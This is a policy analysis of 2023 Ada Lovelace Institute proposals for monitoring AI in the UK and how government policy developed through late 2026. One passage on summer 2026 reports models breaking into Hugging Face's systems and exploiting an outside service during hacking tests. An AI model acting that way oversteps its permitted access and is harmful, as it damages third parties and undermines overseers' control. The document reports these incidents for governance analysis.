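**Notice of large training runs.** The government would ask organisations to tell it when they planned to train a very large model. Leading companies had promised in June 2023 to give it access to their models, but notice before training would give it more warning. Jones admits that nobody yet knew how much time officials would need or how they would use it.

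For the details, Jones refers to Mulani and Whittlestone's plan from the same month, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. Companies would send a "training run report" before and during training, and before and after release. The report would give the amount of compute, the number, type and location of the chips, and the results of any tests for dangerous capabilities. Ideally, the first version would arrive at least a month before training began. One policy manager and two technical experts could run the scheme, so it would cost far less than an ombudsman.

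Schuett and colleagues had also asked about this idea, though Jones does not mention the result. About 78% of respondents agreed that companies should register large training runs with the state. Company staff, whose employers would have to give the notice, seem to have been the least keen. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average score was 0.87, compared with 1.64 for academics, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

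### Units, borders and refusals

The inflation comparison is imperfect because prices share a unit and can be weighted by what households spend, while there is no agreed way to combine parameters, users and accidents. Jones concedes that good statistics take a lot of work and proposes a range of indicators instead of one number. The COVID-19 dashboards, which showed several figures side by side, are therefore probably the better model. Whittlestone and Clark suggest that governments pay researchers to create measures where none exist.

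Progress has been slow. In May 2026, the institute was still urging governments to invest in shared metrics and define success in AI governance, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

British powers also stop at the border, and companies develop many of the most advanced models abroad. Jones acknowledges this and recommends working with other governments on global comparisons, as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was already doing for national AI policies. Jones advises regulators to focus on how organisations use AI within the UK, where their powers apply. This is sensible, but the government would still depend on the goodwill of foreign companies for notice of their training runs.

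Companies can refuse a request. Jones would legislate if necessary, although the paper lists as an open question what powers monitoring would need. Mulani and Whittlestone are more cautious about compulsion because they think it could reduce the amount and quality of what companies share. They also worry that a company might avoid testing for dangers if it had to report the results, so they suggest assurances about how officials would use them. Stein and colleagues, by contrast, worry that a voluntary scheme would get its information mostly from companies that are willing to talk.

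Both concerns seem right, but for different kinds of information. Officials could check the compute used in a training run against a cloud company's records, so a legal duty should work fairly well. The results of a search for dangerous capabilities depend on how hard the company looks, and a law cannot easily make it search more thoroughly.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

Two of the pilots rest on the idea that a model trained with more compute will usually be more capable, and so possibly more dangerous. Jones called compute "currently a promising proxy" and warned that more efficient methods, specialised models or new designs could weaken the link.

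Lawmakers adopted the idea anyway. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts.

Recent research largely bears out Jones's warning. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other ways a capable model can stay under a threshold. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, or adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally.

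Inference is perhaps the biggest gap. A model can give better answers if it reasons at length or tries a problem many times, and this takes compute after training has ended. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴, well below the EU's threshold, in a model that uses more compute at inference. None of the threshold rules that *Beyond Training* reviews attaches any duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends counting inference in any measure of performance.

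Compute thresholds still have defenders, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI development. It describes compute as an indirect but practical proxy, arguing that tests of a model's abilities can find only the dangers testers think to look for, whereas anyone with the right records can count operations. It accepts that a fixed threshold goes out of date and proposes using capability tests to adjust it.

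This research affects the two pilots differently. Jones's compute data would have included inference from the start, so that pilot already addressed the main criticism. The request for notice covers only training runs, so it would miss a modest model that becomes powerful through heavy use at inference. This gap is less serious for a request than for a ban, because an unnecessary notice is only a small burden on a company. But if officials received no notices, they could not assume that nothing important was happening.

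### Watching AI in use

If capability depends increasingly on how people run a model, the government needs to know more about what happens after release. Stein, Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute (who also contributed to Jones's paper) and their colleagues propose linking data on which industries have adopted a model, what people use it for, and what harm follows. For example, incident records alone would show only scattered complaints, but the linked data might show that many employers screen applicants with the same few systems, so that one biased model could shut a person out of jobs across the economy.

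"Keeping an eye on AI" suggests figures that officials could request, such as the volume of inference in each industry and region, or the number of minutes a model is unavailable each month. Britain already has precedents for collecting this kind of data. The Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 allows it to make businesses answer surveys.

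Such monitoring raises problems that barely arise when officials count chips. People type private matters into chatbots, so researchers would need users' consent or reliable ways to make the data anonymous. Figures on use by industry could also reveal a company's plans to its competitors. And some developers release their models for anyone to download. When people run these models on their own hardware, no company receives usage data that the government could request.

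## How UK policy received the proposals before Bletchley, and where they stand now

By July 2023, when the Ada Lovelace Institute published the two papers, the UK Government had already started asking AI companies for information. It later did several things that resemble what Brennan and Jones had proposed, but other people made similar proposals, and the resemblance is weak evidence that the papers influenced the government. The clearest direct citations of the two papers are in the institute's own briefing to the government, and they don't show whether ministers read either paper.

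### Before the papers appeared

In April 2023 the government announced an initial £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce. On 18 June it named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair and gave the Taskforce a mandate to research AI safety, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). That month, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the government early or priority access to their models for research and safety. Mulani and Whittlestone also published their plan for companies to report on large training runs in June.

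The government could not have taken any of this from the July papers. Jones had read Mulani and Whittlestone's plan before publishing, so it was Jones who borrowed from them.

The companies' promise did not include the notice of new training runs that Jones wanted, and the government had no legal means to enforce the promise.

### The institute's briefing

The Ada Lovelace Institute published *Regulating AI in the UK* on 18 July 2023, according to Futurum Group's *UK AI Regulations Criticized*. The Institute's paper contains 18 recommendations for the government and the Taskforce, and draws on two expert roundtables, a legal analysis by the law firm AWO and a national survey. The Institute reports that 62% of survey respondents said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI.

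The briefing refers readers to "AI assurance?" for more on assessing risks and to "Keeping an eye on AI" for more on monitoring, but it changes some of their proposals.

| Proposal | In "Keeping an eye on AI" | In the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident repository | A pilot | A pilot, probably run by the Taskforce |
| Data on compute | A pilot | A pilot, probably run by the Taskforce |
| Notice of large training runs | A pilot that relies on requests to companies | A requirement, first by contract and later by law |
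| Tests for foundation models | Government help in designing benchmarks | A pilot |
| Ombudsman | One of eight tools for regulators, and a costly one | A pilot that needs a "relatively modest investment" |

The request for notice changed most. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the government to build on the companies' June promise, first with contracts, which it could sign quickly, and then with legislation. It also wanted developers to report on all powerful foundation models available in the UK, because it thought the word "frontier" was too hard to define. The reports would include in-house audit results and supply chain information, and the government would get access to training data. Officials would learn much more from this than from a notice that training had begun, but it would need a new Act of Parliament, and the institute acknowledged that parliamentary time was scarce.

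The ombudsman proposal is harder to reconcile with the large budgets Jones's paper gives for existing British schemes. A pilot could cost far less, but the briefing includes no estimate.

The institute repeated several of Brennan's conditions for assurance, but also warned that assurance could become "a point of failure" if policymakers expected too much of a young market. This was a fairly direct criticism of the white paper, because the government was relying on that market to do some of the regulating.

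The press covered the briefing but gave little attention to the monitoring proposals. Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* focuses on regulatory gaps and a bill that would weaken data protection law. It mentions the pilots briefly and names neither paper.

### Parliament and the case for waiting

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed its interim report on 19 July, the day after the briefing came out, and published it on 31 August. The committee therefore had little time to use the institute's July work before agreeing the report, but it cited earlier oral evidence from Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the institute. He had told the committee that regulating AI by context had many advantages but that putting the principles into practice would be the main challenge.

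The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the parliamentary session starting in November. That session was the last chance to legislate before a general election, and the committee thought a new law was otherwise unlikely before late 2025. It also asked the government to examine whether regulators had enough money, staff and powers. These recommendations support the institute's general position more than they support Jones's pilots, since they deal with law and regulators rather than data collection.

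Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had told another committee on 4 July that officials could "probably do lots of this without legislation". He said they would first work out what safeguards they wanted, get access to the models and evaluate them, and that it was too early to say what rules might follow.

This approach had considerable merit. Companies could grant access at once, whereas a bill would take months or years, and ministers did not yet know what to put in one. The EU had to revise its draft AI Act hurriedly when generative AI appeared, as Katherine Holden of techUK pointed out to the House of Lords that autumn.

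### The Lords hearing of 17 October

Holden, Birtwistle and Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute appeared together before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was studying large language models. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows that they agreed on more than their organisations' positions might suggest.

Birtwistle accepted that it made sense to regulate AI close to where people use it. But this required well-funded regulators with adequate powers in every field that AI affects, and the UK did not have them. It had no recruitment regulator, for instance, so nobody had the specific job of applying the white paper's principles to a company like Good AI Recruitment.

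Birtwistle also worried about foundation models. The medicines regulator can tell a developer that its model must not discriminate when it is part of a medical device, but it cannot make the developer fix the same fault for everyone else. Jones had proposed a central body within government partly to deal with this problem. Birtwistle told the Lords that the institute had reached no firm conclusion about which body should do this work, which suggests it was less committed to that part of the proposal by October.

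Birtwistle compared funding for AI regulation with that for aviation, medicines and railways, whose regulators receive tens of millions of pounds a year. Birtwistle did not cost the work or divide the sum between regulators and the central functions. When a peer asked for a figure, Holden agreed that this sum was in the right range.

Holden supported regulation by sector, for much the same reasons as the government. But the UK had more than 95 regulators, and some had not thought about AI at all. techUK therefore wanted extra funding, a shared definition of high-risk AI and a central function independent of ministers. It differed from the institute mainly over new powers. Holden thought many regulators already had enough powers to oversee language models and wanted a detailed review of the risks before they received more.

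Ostmann also broadly welcomed the white paper, but thought it would be wasteful for every regulator to approach AI companies separately and ask for different information. Ostmann mentioned a recent proposal, without naming its source, for developers to register language models in a central database and report on the models' capabilities and on incidents.

This would serve some of the purposes of Jones's repository and central body, but companies would register models after developing them, so officials would get less warning than from notice of a training run. The papers' influence is also hard to trace, because several people were suggesting similar things in 2023 and none of the three witnesses mentioned either of the July papers by name.

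Birtwistle conceded that legislation would come too late to govern the next round of AI products, so he wanted governments to secure detailed commitments from companies at the coming summit and later use them as the basis of a legal framework. He and Sunak therefore disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards, when a company might stop cooperating.

### What existed by 2 November 2023

The government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. By then it had made uneven progress on the five things the institute's papers had asked for or hoped to use.

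The government had got furthest with the central risk function, which was its own idea. Birtwistle told the Lords that the Office for AI, a government unit, was setting it up. But witnesses at the October hearing were still waiting for the roadmap for the central functions, which had been due by the end of September. Holden said that the Secretary of State had promised further details by the end of the year. The Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence*, from about the same time, doubted whether the planned functions would form a central unit with enough ability and authority to coordinate the regulators.

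UK bodies were also doing some work on assurance, most of it older than Brennan's paper. The CDEI had published a collection of assurance techniques on 7 June. The AI Standards Hub, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute and two other bodies, was helping regulators and companies find relevant standards. In September the government announced that four digital regulators would pilot a joint advisory service for companies. Jones had listed such services among the tools for regulators, but the government had already chosen this project for funding in 2022. None of these measures required companies to have their AI systems assessed.

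The government relied on voluntary reporting for training runs. In October it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which described practices that AI companies could adopt, including reporting on their models and sharing information with government. If an outside proposal influenced this part of the paper, Mulani and Whittlestone's detailed plan is at least as likely a source as Jones's short description of a pilot.

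The government does not appear to have started the incident repository or the regular collection of compute data before the summit. Two weeks earlier, Ostmann still described incident reporting as something others had proposed. One possible reason is that the institute had suggested giving this work to the Taskforce, which was set up to research the safety of the most advanced models. Keeping a record of rejected job applicants and wrongly refused benefits did not obviously fit that role.

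### From the Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

In November 2023 the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in early 2025. An OECD catalogue entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), describes it as the UK's national body for research on advanced AI and for evaluating models.

It has become good at this. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article by CEPA, a Washington think tank. For example, British testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025.

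The government published the AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It found that the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems can complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. In the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government was building the capability "to understand these systems as they evolve, not after the fact".

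That sentence is similar to Jones's argument, and a doubling time is the kind of result that repeated measurement makes possible. But the resemblance is only partial, and it does not show that Jones's paper influenced the work. The AI Security Institute tests what advanced models can do, which none of the three pilots would have covered. Its work is closer to the programme of tests that the Ada Lovelace Institute added in its briefing.

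The tests also do not measure how well the government's own safeguards work. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in a report, *Measuring Up*, that public services might adopt AI faster than the government could evaluate it. According to Think Digital Partners, policymakers had concentrated on principles, frameworks and voluntary commitments, and had paid much less attention to whether these worked.

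### Testing that depends on goodwill

In an assessment of the official testing system published in July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute praised the AI Security Institute's technical ability but found that the agency still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and had little connection with regulators who could act on its results. MLex reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a dedicated regulator that would compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. In 2023 Jones had left open what powers the proposed central body would have.

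Several incidents that summer made the question more urgent. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 6 August, Meta reported that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service during a test by a security firm. Britain had not announced compulsory testing before release at that point, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

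The voluntary arrangement then faltered. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. In October the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to Telegraph reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

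The access that the companies promised in June 2023 therefore lasted long enough to produce useful results, which is a point in Sunak's favour, but it was also as fragile as the Ada Lovelace Institute had feared. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the AI Security Institute highly effective but conclude that its way of working has been under threat because it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

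A British law would probably have helped in a dispute with a company, since the government could have made access a condition of selling the model in the UK. It is less clear that the law would have helped in a dispute with the White House, because an American company given contradictory orders by the two governments might have withdrawn its model from Britain.

### The position in late 2026

The government has continued to publish guidance on assurance, issuing *Introduction to AI assurance* in February 2024 and later a roadmap for third-party assurance. These address some of the obstacles Brennan identified, such as the lack of skills and agreed methods, but they leave companies free to decide whether to have an assessment.

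Two parliamentary committees have recently found much the same gaps the institute described in 2023. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and that as a result people harmed by AI systems may be unable to get redress. It also objected that large developers can pass legal liability on to the businesses that use their models. The government's reply was due on 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

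The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten critical gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The table compares the five proposals from 2023 with this list.

| Proposal | Related gap in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incident repository | No compulsory reporting of incidents |
| Data on compute | None listed |
| Notice of large training runs | Insufficient controls on training |
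| Central risk function | No definition of acceptable harms or thresholds for risk |
| Assurance standards | No independent verification of safety claims |

The committee's recommendations match the papers' proposals only loosely. A public repository could exist without compulsory reporting, for example, and controls on training go well beyond requiring notice of it. The committee also wants powers that neither Brennan nor Jones proposed, such as the power to halt a model's deployment. Data on compute seems to have dropped out of the debate, at least as a priority for legislation.

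Ministers remain reluctant to legislate. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan told the Labour Party conference in September that there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Even if this is correct, it does not address models that companies develop abroad and sell in Britain, which are most of the models the AI Security Institute tests.

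The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has put more emphasis on international agreement. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight of AI, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

Such an agreement could give officials information from companies beyond the reach of British law, which a national repository could not. But it would need the consent of other governments, including those of the United States and China, where companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could start its own public record of incidents without waiting for those governments.
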